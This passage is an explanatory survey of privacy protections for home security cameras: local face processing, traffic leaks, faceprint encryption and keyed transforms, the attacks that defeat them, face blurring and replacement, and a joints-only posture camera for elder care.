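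Local processing can make it harder for bystanders to find out what face data a household holds. Apple cannot read a family's encrypted face library, so it cannot tell a courier whether their face is in it or delete the face. The courier has to ask the householder, who may not answer. A regulator or court investigating the householder would have the same difficulty, because Apple has no readable records to hand over.

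Google does not seem to think that storing face data locally resolves the legal question. According to its Nest Aware help page, face recognition is unavailable on Nest cameras in Illinois as a precaution, with no exception for models that keep face data on the device. Google could defend its newer cameras with the argument that worked for Apple's phone unlocking, but it has so far preferred not to rely on it.

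Local processing does not protect people from a controlling owner. Apple's *HomeKit data security* explains that the person who set up the home, or anyone with editing rights, can add other users. An abusive partner who set up the system therefore has access and decides who else gets it. An employer can see from the alerts when a nanny arrives, whether a hub or a server produced them. Nannies who worry more about their employers than about camera companies would gain little from Apple's design, and some might prefer a company to hold the footage.

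AppleInsider's *Apple's home camera will tell you who's home without showing video footage* (2026) reports a rumour of a camera that would describe activity in text and never show the video. This would partly limit what the owner can see. An employer, for example, could no longer watch how a nanny plays with a child. But a written log of who came home and when is the kind of record that helps an abuser or a suspicious employer, and it is quicker to review than video.

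### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the contents of a video but not when a camera sends data or how much it sends. The amount can reveal movement in a room because compression stores mostly what has changed since the previous frame. An empty room produces little data, and a person walking through it produces more.

An observer could therefore often tell from the upload rate, without watching the video, when something is moving in front of the camera. Past traffic might also help the observer predict when there will be activity in the home.

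The timing of a camera's uploads can suggest when people are home, though it reveals nothing about their faces. Regular uploads at 8.50 on weekday mornings suggest that somebody arrives then, and a long period without uploads suggests that nobody is home. A burglar could learn as much by watching the house, but an internet provider, or an intruder in its network, could do it for thousands of homes at once.

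Apple's design probably reduces this leak but does not eliminate it. The hub uploads a clip only after finding something significant, so a swaying branch may cause no internet traffic. But this also makes each remaining upload a more reliable sign that something happened. Someone within range of the home's Wi-Fi might also notice bursts of data between the camera and the hub, even when nothing leaves the house.

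A camera could hide its activity by sending data at a constant rate and filling the quiet periods with meaningless bytes. At 2 megabits per second, it would send 21.6 gigabytes a day, whereas ten minutes of real footage at the same rate would need 0.15 gigabytes. Holding clips back and uploading them at fixed times would use much less data, but the owner would have to wait for the picture of a burglar.

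### How common these protections are

Apple and Google are unusually large companies, so their documents are little evidence of what other manufacturers offer. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy protections that researchers have proposed for smart homes with the ones that manufacturers tell customers about. Its results cover smart home devices in general, including speakers as well as cameras.

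The review of research covered work published between 2005 and 2025 in leading security, privacy and human-computer interaction venues. The search found 295 papers. Excluding 178 that did not propose or evaluate a protection, or did not concern smart homes, left 117, although the reported breakdown into full papers, posters and workshop papers adds up to only 113. Two researchers classified the protections, first on a shared sample to check that they agreed and then separately.

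The search required the phrase "privacy protection" or "privacy protection mechanism" in the title or abstract, along with a term for smart homes or connected devices. It would have missed a paper on blurring faces that used neither phrase there. Zhang and colleagues tried adding words such as "encryption" and "anonymity" and found few more relevant papers, so it is less likely that the search missed many.

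To survey commercial products, they took product names from the top 100 web search results in September 2025 and looked up each product on its manufacturer's website and in any white papers they could find there. This gave 86 types of device from 46 manufacturers. The sample probably favours well-known brands over the cheap rebranded cameras that run on platforms like Meari's.

The protections that manufacturers documented had little in common with those that researchers proposed. Manufacturers mostly described ways to manage data after collecting it, such as options to delete it. They also described a few practical protections, mainly app settings, local processing, and physical controls such as mute buttons. Their documents included none of the researchers' more advanced proposals, such as new forms of access control, which might have helped people who share a home with the owner.

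Part of that absence is unsurprising, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a company has little reason to advertise an algorithm that users never see, even if it uses one. The missing access controls are harder to excuse, because few people will find a control that isn't documented. The emphasis on deletion also favours owners. A delete button in the owner's app does not help a courier who has no account, and it works only after the camera has recorded the face.

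Most of the papers proposing protections neglected cost and compatibility with other products, and lacked trials in real homes and legal analysis. BLINDSPOT, the smartphone prototype that blurs bystanders at their request, has some of the same limits. A brand that buys finished cameras and cloud service from a supplier would need to know what such a feature costs and whether the supplier's software can run it.

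Zhang and colleagues read documents and did not test devices, so they left out any protection that a manufacturer did not mention. They also could not tell whether a manufacturer had delivered the protections it described, and would have credited Eufy with local storage in 2022.

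## Protecting stored faceprints

Ordinary encryption protects a face library only when it is not in use. To compare a courier's face with the stored faceprints, the software has to decrypt them, and anyone who controls the software can then copy them. Researchers have worked on two main ways to avoid this. One scrambles each faceprint with a secret key so that only faceprints scrambled with the same key can match. The other compares faceprints while they are still encrypted.

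### What the standard requires

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets three requirements for protected biometric data:

- Irreversibility: nobody can feasibly recover the original faceprint from the protected version.
- Unlinkability: nobody can tell that protected faceprints in two databases belong to the same person.
- Renewability, or revocability: after a leak, the operator can cancel the protected faceprint and make a new one from the same face.

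*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) counts preserved accuracy as a fourth requirement. *FaceAnonyMixer* (2025) compares renewability to resetting a password and says irreversibility should hold even if a thief has both the protected faceprint and the key.

Suppose a thief steals the faceprint libraries of 20 households that have all saved the same courier's face. If the faceprints are irreversible, the thief can't use template inversion to get a picture of the courier. If they are unlinkable, the thief can't tell that the 20 records belong to one person and so can't work out the delivery route. If they are renewable, each household can replace its record so that the stolen copy no longer matches.

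### Changing a faceprint with a secret key

PolyProtect is a keyed transformation for faceprints. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, describe how it turns five neighbouring numbers of a faceprint into one:

p = c1 × v1^e1 + c2 × v2^e2 + c3 × v3^e3 + c4 × v4^e4 + c5 × v5^e5

Here v1 to v5 are numbers from the faceprint, and the key consists of the coefficients (the c's) and the exponents (the e's). The coefficients are five different nonzero whole numbers between -50 and 50, and the exponents are the numbers 1 to 5 in a secret order. The software then moves along the faceprint and repeats the calculation with the same key.

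The example faceprint (0.6, 0.8, 0) shows, on a smaller scale, how the result depends on the coefficients and exponents. With coefficients 10, -20 and 30 and exponents 2, 1 and 3, it becomes 10 × 0.36 - 20 × 0.8 + 0 = -12.4. With coefficients -5, 40 and 7 and exponents 1, 3 and 2, the same faceprint gives 17.48.

To recognise a visitor, the system computes an ordinary faceprint, transforms it with the key and compares the result with the stored one. If each person in the library has a separate key, the system repeats the transformation and comparison for each person, which is little work for 50 people. To cancel a leaked record, the operator chooses a new key and measures the person again.

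If the software moves along the faceprint five numbers at a time, it reduces 512 numbers to 103. That gives a thief 103 equations with 512 unknowns, so infinitely many faceprints would fit them. But the thief only needs a faceprint close enough to the original to pass the match threshold.

### If the key leaks too

Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tested PolyProtect against an attacker who has the protected faceprint, the method and the key. They used a standard numerical solver to search for a faceprint whose protected version pointed in the same direction as the stolen one. They tested the attack on faceprints from two recognition networks and three sets of pictures, showing 337, 197 and 70 people. With random keys, between 68.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded at a false match rate of 0.1%. Earlier tests had made PolyProtect look safer than it was because their solver tried to match the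 size of the numbers in the protected faceprint as well as its direction.

The proposed remedy is to attack each key before using it. The software picks a random key, tries to invert the result and, if it succeeds, discards the key and picks another. With keys chosen this way, at most 4.4% of the attacks succeeded. In the recommended setting, the search for each person discarded 440 to 480 keys on average and took 25 to 30 minutes. A full library of 50 people could need about 25 hours of computing.

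In a later paper, *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) made this much more practical. They searched for keys using random numbers instead of faces, then applied one key to everybody in a database. At most 1.1% of attacks succeeded. A camera maker could therefore find good keys in its own laboratory and give one to each home.

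But the safer keys make recognition less accurate. Of the three sets of pictures, the one taken by a near-infrared camera in a parked car is probably closest to a doorbell's view at night. On that set, one network missed 1.4% of true matches without protection and 5.8% with the safer keys, so a family would go unrecognised about four times as often. On studio-quality portraits, the miss rate rose from 0.1% to 1.4%.

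"Irreversible" also means only that known attacks fail. Changing the distance measure was enough to defeat the random keys, and adding a face generator might make attacks on the selected keys more successful.

### Who holds the key

Different keys make it hard to link records. In the later paper, when Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues protected each faceprint with a different random key, about 90% of pairs from the same person failed to match. This was a problem because they were designing a system for distributing humanitarian aid and wanted to catch people who registered twice. Using a single key for the whole database solves this problem, but it makes records within the database linkable.

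For home cameras, one key per household seems a sensible compromise. The software could compare faces within a home, but a thief who stole two households' faceprints usually couldn't match faces between them.

Transforming faceprints with a separate key for each household would not stop Ring from searching every library for a courier if Ring kept the keys. It could transform the courier's faceprint with each household's key in turn. Keeping the keys on the owners' devices would prevent this, but those devices would then have to do the matching.

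### Comparing encrypted faceprints

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do the matching without a key that can decrypt the library. The similarity score is a sum of products:

s = x1 × y1 + x2 × y2 + … + x512 × y512

The x's are the numbers in the stored faceprint, and the y's are the numbers in the visitor's. The server has the x's only in encrypted form, but the encryption lets it multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one and add two encrypted numbers. Both operations give the correct answer in encrypted form.

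Suppose the server holds (0.6, 0.8, 0) in encrypted form and the visitor's faceprint is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The server multiplies the encrypted 0.6 by 0.8 and the encrypted 0.8 by 0.6, and gets an encrypted 0.48 each time. The third product is an encrypted zero. The server adds the three products and gets an encrypted 0.96, which it cannot read.

A server can also compare a visitor's faceprint with many stored ones at once. It packs the first number of every stored faceprint into one encrypted block, the second number of each into another, and so on. It then multiplies each block by the corresponding number in the visitor's faceprint and adds the results to get everyone's scores.

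Some device still has to decrypt the scores. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) assume that the sensor holds the key, because a break-in would expose the faceprints if the matching server held it. In a home, the sensor would be the camera or perhaps a hub. In *IDFace*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) use a separate key server, which decrypts every score and reports the best match only if it passes the threshold.

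Homomorphic encryption protects better against a search of all homes than a keyed transformation whose keys the company holds, provided each household's key stays on its own devices. Ring could still compare a photograph with every encrypted library, but it couldn't read the scores without help from the owners' devices. However, anyone who obtains a household's decryption key can read its whole library, so homomorphic encryption fails the strict test in *FaceAnonyMixer*.

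IDFace also leaves the visitor's faceprint unencrypted. Kim and colleagues consider encrypting it "overkill" when the aim is safe storage, but accept that it matters when an outside cloud company does the matching. With a cloud doorbell, that company would receive a readable faceprint of the courier at every visit and could quietly build its own unprotected library of faceprints. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) encrypts both the stored faceprint and the visitor's, so a doorbell system using its design would need a device in the home to compute the visitor's faceprint first.

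### A library of 50 or a database of millions

The 2018 paper named the amount of computation required as the main obstacle, especially for multiplying encrypted numbers. IDFace avoids multiplication by replacing the 341 numbers farthest from zero in a 512-number faceprint with 1 or -1 and the rest with 0, so the server only has to add and subtract. In its fastest setting, it keeps only 63 of the visitor's numbers.

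On a desktop computer with an eight-core Intel i7-11700K processor, IDFace searched about a million encrypted faceprints in 0.126 seconds in its fastest setting and 0.753 seconds in its most accurate one, compared with 0.063 seconds for an unprotected search. These timings used random numbers in place of faceprints, which should not affect the speed. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy separately on real photographs. On a standard set of news photographs, the fastest setting scored 99.82%, the same as without protection. On pictures of people at different ages, it scored 97.23%, compared with 98.00% without protection. In a harder search test, with false alarms held at 1%, correct identifications fell from 96.42% to 95.19%.

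By their estimate, the 2018 method would need about 6,200 seconds for a million people on the same computer. That is far too slow for an airport, but at the same rate 50 people would take about 0.3 seconds. Speed has therefore not been a serious obstacle to protecting a home faceprint library for years, at least on a desktop processor.

The storage IDFace needs depends on whether it uses CKKS or Paillier encryption. CKKS packs so many faceprints into one batch that a library of 50 people takes as much space as one of 20,000. The last two columns show the published totals scaled down to a single batch.

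| IDFace with | People per batch | Search of a million | Storage for 50 people | Search of 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | 20,480 to 32,768 | 0.13 to 0.75 seconds | About 130 megabytes | About 4 to 15 milliseconds |
| Paillier | 243 to 342 | 7 to 43 seconds | About 0.5 megabytes | About 2 to 10 milliseconds |

An unprotected library of 50 faceprints takes about 0.1 megabytes. The CKKS version would not fit on the simplest cameras, which have a few megabytes of storage. The Paillier version looks much worse in the main comparison but would suit a home better, although a camera's processor would be far slower than the one in the test. IDFace was built for places such as airports and office entrances, but it could also be used with a small library.

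Keyed transformations can also speed up an encrypted search. *Secure and Scalable Face Retrieval via Cancelable Product Quantization* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes cutting each faceprint into pieces and replacing each piece with the number of the nearest entry in a codebook. A secret key distorts the pieces and shuffles the codebook, and the operator can cancel the key and issue another. The server uses these numbers to pick five likely candidates, then compares only those five under homomorphic encryption.

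On 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, this method took about 6 milliseconds per search, compared with 3.5 seconds for encrypted comparison with everybody. Both methods put the right person first 95.77% of the time when faceprints were shortened to 128 numbers. With only 32 numbers, the faster method was slightly less accurate. For a home library, cutting 50 candidates to five would save too little time to justify the added complexity.

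Homomorphic encryption, which lets faceprints be matched while encrypted, is worth the trouble mainly when the company's servers do the comparing, as Ring's do. A home hub that recognises faces itself doesn't need it, because the hub would hold the key and an intruder who took over the hub could read the faceprints anyway. Ordinary encryption of the stored file would protect them nearly as well.

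### What a match score reveals

Even perfect encryption can't protect a stored faceprint from an attacker who can submit any faceprint and see the score. For example, if the stored faceprint is (0.6, 0.8, 0), submitting (1, 0, 0) returns 0.6, which is the first number. Submitting (0, 1, 0) returns 0.8, and (0, 0, 1) returns 0. Each score gives the attacker one linear equation in the stored numbers, so 512 well-chosen queries are enough to recover a full 512-number faceprint.

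Fewer scores are often enough to rebuild a faceprint, because real faceprints vary more in some directions than in others. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, chose queries along the directions in which faces differ most and rebuilt faceprints almost exactly from about 50 scores.

Newer encrypted systems return only yes or no, but an attacker can still reconstruct a stored faceprint from many such answers. The attacker first submits faceprints until one passes, which takes about 1,000 tries at a false match rate of 0.1%. The attacker then takes a faceprint that fails and repeatedly halves the gap between the two, testing the midpoint each time. After about 20 tests, this finds a point where the similarity almost equals the match threshold, which gives one equation for the stored faceprint. Finding 512 such points takes another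 10,240 queries. Solving the equations produced a faceprint almost identical to the stored one in 97.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the system. Using a face generator to rule out unrealistic solutions cut the total to about 2,000 queries.

In the January paper, Rahimi and colleagues then turned the recovered faceprints into pictures, which the system accepted more than 98% of the time. The attack works regardless of the type of encryption because it uses only the system's outputs.

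To carry out this attack, someone has to feed chosen numbers straight into the matching software, for example after taking over the camera. Holding photographs up to a doorbell wouldn't work. The company may be better placed to do it, because it runs the matching and might receive each result to send the alert. The owner's device could limit the damage by capping how many queries it answers each day. With a cap of 50, an attacker who saw scores could finish in a day, while one who saw only yes or no would need about 40 days. A much lower cap might annoy a busy household.

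### Federated learning protects training photographs

Federated learning instead addresses how to train a recognition network without collecting everyone's photographs. Each device trains a copy of the network on its own photographs and sends only the changes in the network's settings to a server. The server averages these changes, usually giving more weight to devices with more data, and sends out the updated network.

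In *Federated Learning Method for Preserving Privacy in Face Recognition System*, Solomon and Woubie (2024) tested federated learning on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity pictures. The shared network performed almost as well as the networks trained on individual devices. This is a fairly easy comparison because it doesn't include a network trained on all the pictures in one place. Muhammed, Marcos and Gonçalves, in *Federated Learning for Secure and Privacy-Preserving Facial Recognition*, note that central training usually has an advantage because its data is larger and more varied.

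The model updates that a device sends can also reveal its pictures. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images, including faces, from these updates alone. They started with random noise, calculated the update it would produce, and adjusted the noise until its update matched the one the device had sent. The attack worked on small images and small batches, so it doesn't show that every update exposes a recognisable face.

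Face recognition adds a more direct leak, because the network may learn a list of numbers for each person during training, much like a faceprint, and some systems upload it. If a device holds only its owner's face, that list describes one identifiable person. Muhammed and colleagues describe a method that adds noise so that an attacker cannot rebuild the face from the list. Another defence, secure aggregation, lets the server see only the combined changes from many devices. In Solomon and Woubie's experiment without secure aggregation, the shared network came closer to the individual networks than it did with it.

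None of this protects a courier's stored profile. After training, the camera still computes a faceprint at the door and keeps it. If the camera trains on the pictures in its library, it also uses the courier's face to improve a product without the courier's permission.

### What camera makers document

No home camera maker appears to document using any of these methods for faces, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' survey of manufacturers. Apple and Google do have the technology, though. Apple has used homomorphic encryption since 2024 to recognise landmarks in iPhone photos, and Solomon and Woubie list Google's phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" among the products that use federated learning.

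## Removing faces from home video

Face obfuscation blurs, masks or replaces the faces in a video. Encrypting faceprints alone leaves those faces visible to anyone who can open the video.

An older woman who lives alone might agree to a camera so that a carer can see whether she has fallen, which doesn't require seeing her face. In *A review on visual privacy preservation techniques for active and assisted living*, Ravi, Climent-Pérez and Florez-Revuelta (2023) point out that carers usually know who the resident is, so hiding her identity from them achieves little. They consider it more important to protect her bodily privacy, for example while she showers. Blurring her face would help if a stranger obtained the video, but it wouldn't stop the carer from seeing her undress.

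### Blurring, averaging and replacing

Blurring replaces each pixel in the face with a weighted average of the pixels around it. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this spreads the information out without removing it. The paper's attack starts with a guess at the original face, blurs it the same way, and adjusts the guess until the result matches the blurred picture. It worked on the blurring tools in standard software, but the attacker has to know the exact method and settings.

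Pixelation divides the face into blocks and fills each with its average colour. Four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40 all become 25. Many other sets of four pixels have the same average, so the original values cannot be worked out from it. Mahloujifar and colleagues could not reliably reverse pixelation when the blocks were large enough. Covering the face with a black box removes all the detail beneath it.

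Software may still recognise a blurred face that looks anonymous to a carer, so an attacker may not need to reverse the blur. In *FDeID-Toolbox*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) tested whether recognition software could match altered faces to the right people, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%. On a standard set of news photographs, one network matched 98.4% of the unaltered faces, 98.3% after moderate blurring and 93.5% after heavier blurring. Blurring worked better on photographs of people at different ages, where the heavier setting cut another network's matches from 95.6% to 57.7%.

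A method called k-Same replaces each face in a group of k similar faces with the group's average face. If k is 5, a recogniser choosing among the five people can be right at most one time in five. In the same benchmark, averaging five faces cut matches to 3.5%, and averaging ten did not reduce them further.

The one-in-five limit assumes that the attacker has no other clues, but a video from a one-person flat almost certainly shows the tenant. If every frame mixes the woman's real face with those of four new strangers, an attacker can also average many frames, and the strangers' faces will tend to cancel out. The method also needs a large collection of faces and produces low-quality pictures, according to *Person de-Identification* (Khan, Topham and colleagues, 2024).

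Replacing the face looks much better. A network generates a new face with the same pose, expression and direction of gaze, so a carer could still see whether the woman was in pain. But the new face can carry faint traces of the old one, and another network can be trained to detect them. In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) at least partly reversed 11 of 15 face anonymisation methods. They argue that earlier tests overstated the protection by assuming the attacker did not know the pictures had been altered.

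In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) attacked newer face-replacement methods by training a network on pairs of original and replaced faces to restore the originals. For five methods that redraw the face directly, recognisers found the right person from the restored faces at least 72% of the time on average, and often 99% to 100%.

Their own method, HYDRO, adds random noise to the new face to destroy the traces, and a second network then cleans up the picture. The same attack succeeded only 2% to 8% of the time, even when trained on HYDRO's output. Only the team ran that test, and the method needs far more computing power than a cheap camera has. A basic version of its network took 36 milliseconds per picture on a workstation graphics card.

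The replacement face in a video must also stay the same from one frame to the next. *Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos* (2025) describes one method whose faces changed noticeably between frames, and another whose faces looked steady but barely hid the original person. Even a good, steady replacement works like a permanent false name. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) reports that with one method, software given a protected picture of someone found another protected picture of the same person 92% of the time. An outsider with months of footage could therefore follow the woman's visitors from week to week without seeing their real faces.

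### Every face in every frame

All these methods change only the faces that the detector finds. At 10 frames a second, a one-minute visit produces 600 frames. A detector that misses the face in 1% of them leaves about six clear pictures, and a recogniser can identify the person from just one. Somebody lying on the floor with their head turned sideways is probably harder to detect than somebody facing the camera. Attackers can also use printed patterns to make detectors fail.

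*RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of first-person video for training robots, partly addresses the problem of missed faces. Its software links detections of the same face across frames, so if it misses the face in one frame, it can use the frames before and after to work out where to blur. It also enlarges each blurred area by 15%. Because this method needs later frames to fill a gap, a carer's live view would need a short delay.

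A more sensitive detector misses fewer faces but blurs more things that are not faces. *RoboCap-10k* allows one such mistake every 20 frames. Khan and colleagues describe an older system that averaged two per frame, and that much blurring could easily cover whatever the carer needed to see.

### Recognising a person without the face

Even perfect face replacement leaves the body visible. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) altered 50 short clips in several ways and tested whether software could match people in the original clips to those in the altered clips. Random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

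| What the software changed | Matched by body and clothes | Matched by face | Matched by gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Replaced the face | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Blurred the whole person | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Replaced the whole person | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |
| Painted the whole person grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% |

Replacing the face made no real difference to recognition by body and clothes. However, the software compared the beginning of each clip with its end, so people were in the same place and wearing the same clothes. Recognising someone a week later would be harder. In a second test, on museum video, the software matched only 29.4% of people, with or without face replacement.

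Replacing the whole person is the most attractive option in the table, but it suits a carer badly. MOSAIC, the method for this, processes up to 81 frames together, so it cannot provide a live view. The new person's joints also lined up only loosely with the original's, which matters if the carer has to judge whether someone fell or sat down. A grey silhouette would show a fall more faithfully, but it would not work with much existing software, because a standard detector found only 8% of people once they were painted grey.

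### How StickFigure turns a person into 76 bytes

StickFigure, the posture-tracking camera that Han and Wu built, sends no picture at all during monitoring. For each frame it analyses, it goes through these steps:

1. The sensor delivers a colour picture of 144 by 144 pixels.
2. A neural network estimates the positions of 12 points: the head, the torso, and both shoulders, elbows, wrists, knees and ankles.
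3. A much smaller network corrects the elbows and wrists, which the first network places least reliably.
4. The camera packs the positions into a 76-byte record, with a confidence value for each joint, a number that shows the order of the records and a check for transmission errors.
5. It sends the record and discards the picture.

Other software then works out from the sequence of records whether the person is walking, sitting or lying down.

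All this runs on an STM32H753, a 480-megahertz chip with 1 megabyte of working memory. The network's intermediate results are harder to fit than the network itself. Their size in bytes is height × width × channels, where each channel is one layer of features. At 72 by 72 positions and 48 channels, they take up 248,832 bytes, about a quarter of the chip's memory. Halving the height and width divides that size by four, so Han and Wu use few channels at first and add more only after the network has shrunk the picture.

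The camera produced about eight skeletons a second, and 95% of them were ready within 0.107 seconds of the picture being taken. A fall takes longer than that, so the delay should not matter to a carer.

The small network makes StickFigure less accurate than the best larger system. On recordings of 40 people doing 20 kinds of activity, StickFigure placed 78.4% of joints correctly, meaning within a tenth of the person's size in the picture. Software using its skeletons identified 75.0% of the activities. The best larger system placed 85.6% of joints correctly and identified 90.3% of activities, but needed about 150 times as much arithmetic per frame.

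The network located joints less accurately in unfamiliar rooms. After Han and Wu adapted it using one picture of each empty room, it placed 66% to 74% of joints correctly in three rooms. The setup picture is an exception to the rule that no image leaves the camera, but shrinking it to 36 by 36 pixels first worked about as well.

### The 96.45% score

The best result comes from a small test. Han and Wu monitored one elderly person during the daytime on three days, but had no record of the person's actual activity to check the results against. They then labelled a separate session of about 40 minutes, again with one person. The software sorted the activity into four states and scored 96.45% on a measure that weights the states equally and penalises both missed and false detections. A small network used for comparison scored 89.31%.

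That result is encouraging for one person in one place, but it is weak evidence for other people or homes, and there is no separate score for falls. The software switched to a wrong state 91 times in the session, or more than twice a minute. Most of these errors must have been brief, given the high score, but a fall alarm that went off at every switch would be useless. The alarm would have to wait until the person seemed to have been on the floor for several seconds.

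### Comparing the data with ordinary video

At 8.222 records a second, StickFigure sends:

76 bytes × 8.222 = 625 bytes a second, or about 5 kilobits a second

An ordinary camera that streams at 2 megabits a second sends 21.6 gigabytes of video a day, 400 times the 54 megabytes needed to send joint positions.

The smaller stream needs less bandwidth and storage. Sending data at a constant rate to hide activity from an observer also takes much less bandwidth.

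### What a stream of joints leaves out and gives away

StickFigure protects privacy better than a face blur when detection fails. A face that the blur's detector misses stays visible in the video, whereas StickFigure lets no picture leave the camera even when it misses a person. However, a carer may then not learn that the person has fallen.

The camera cannot tell a visitor from an intruder, since both appear as 12 points. It also cannot show what somebody is carrying, whether a person on the floor is bleeding, or whether a cry came from pain or laughter. The design is meant for rooms with one person in them, so when a carer comes to help, the camera cannot reliably tell the two people apart.

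The joints also reveal something about identity, because people differ in their proportions and in how they move. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) trained software on skeletons of 40 people, and it identified the right person in 75.4% of new clips, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Those skeletons had 25 joints in three dimensions, so StickFigure's 12 joints in two dimensions may reveal less. Han and Wu did not test this, but the experiment would be fairly easy to run because they took their activity recordings from the same collection of 40 people.

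An attacker needs labelled recordings of a person to identify them from a skeleton. This requirement protects a courier quite well but a nanny much less, because her employer knows who is in the house, and distinguishing her from two parents and a toddler is far easier than picking her out of 40 strangers.

Carr and colleagues tried to remove identity from the skeletons by shifting the joints an average of about 21 centimetres as the frames arrived. Software trained on the altered skeletons still identified the right person in 43% of clips, and the strongest attack reached 49%. Activity recognition fell only from 89% to 84% after retraining, but existing activity software fell to 37%, so a carer's fall detector would not work properly until its maker updated it. An earlier method that gave each person somebody else's proportions cut identification to 12%, but activity recognition dropped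 to 55% even with retraining.

Buyers also have to trust the firmware, the software built into the camera. The chip handles a full picture before discarding it, and an update could change what the chip does with that picture. In a 144-by-144-pixel picture of a whole person, the face probably has too few pixels to be recognized. But the firmware could set the sensor, an OV2640, to take much sharper pictures.

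Han and Wu suggest restricting the camera's outgoing connection to valid 76-byte records, sent at about the normal rate, but they have not yet built this safeguard. It would stop live video, because one raw picture takes up 41,472 bytes, as much as 546 records, and would take more than a minute to send this way. Dishonest firmware could still hide a 2-kilobyte faceprint among the joint positions, since it would fit into about 27 records, or just over three seconds of normal traffic.

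### Lenses and sensors that never capture a clear face

The remaining option is to prevent the camera from ever capturing a clear picture. In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) treat the choice between changing the sensor and changing the software as mainly a question of whom to trust. With software, the camera holds an identifiable picture, at least briefly.

The simplest way to avoid recording faces is to use a sensor with very few pixels. Researchers have recognised activities in video of 16 by 12 pixels, which is 192 pixels for the entire room, about a quarter of what Frigate requires by default for a single face. No later update can restore detail that the sensor never recorded. But such a sensor can't locate elbows and wrists the way StickFigure does, so it suits coarse questions, such as whether somebody is standing or lying down.

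Other designs use a specially shaped lens that scrambles the light before it reaches the sensor, and a network trained to work with the result. These need more caution, because software may still identify someone from an image that looks meaningless to a person. *LenslessFace* (2024), for example, describes a camera with no lens, built specifically to verify faces. If a lens only blurs the image, software may partly reverse the blur, as it may with blurring done in software.

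### Which household purposes survive

| Method | Noticing a fall | Knowing who is at the door | Identifying a burglar | Hiding the body from a carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred face | Yes | Only from clothes and build | Clothes and build only | No |
| Generated face | Yes | Only from clothes and build | Clothes and build, with a misleading face | No |
| Whole person replaced | Later, and less reliably | No | No | Mostly |
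| Joints only | Yes, if the software works | No | No | Yes |
| Very low-resolution sensor | Probably | No | No | Mostly |

These methods fit better indoors, where people usually use a camera to check that someone is all right. None of them suits a doorbell, because its owner wants to know who is outside. The woman in the example could have a joints-only camera in the bathroom and an ordinary one at the front door, and she and her carer would lose very little that they need.

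Reversible face replacement might still let camera owners identify a burglar. Wei and colleagues describe methods in which a secret key restores the original face, so the owner could keep altered video and restore a face only after a break-in. But this protects people only from those without the key. A nanny's employer would have the key and could restore her face at any time.
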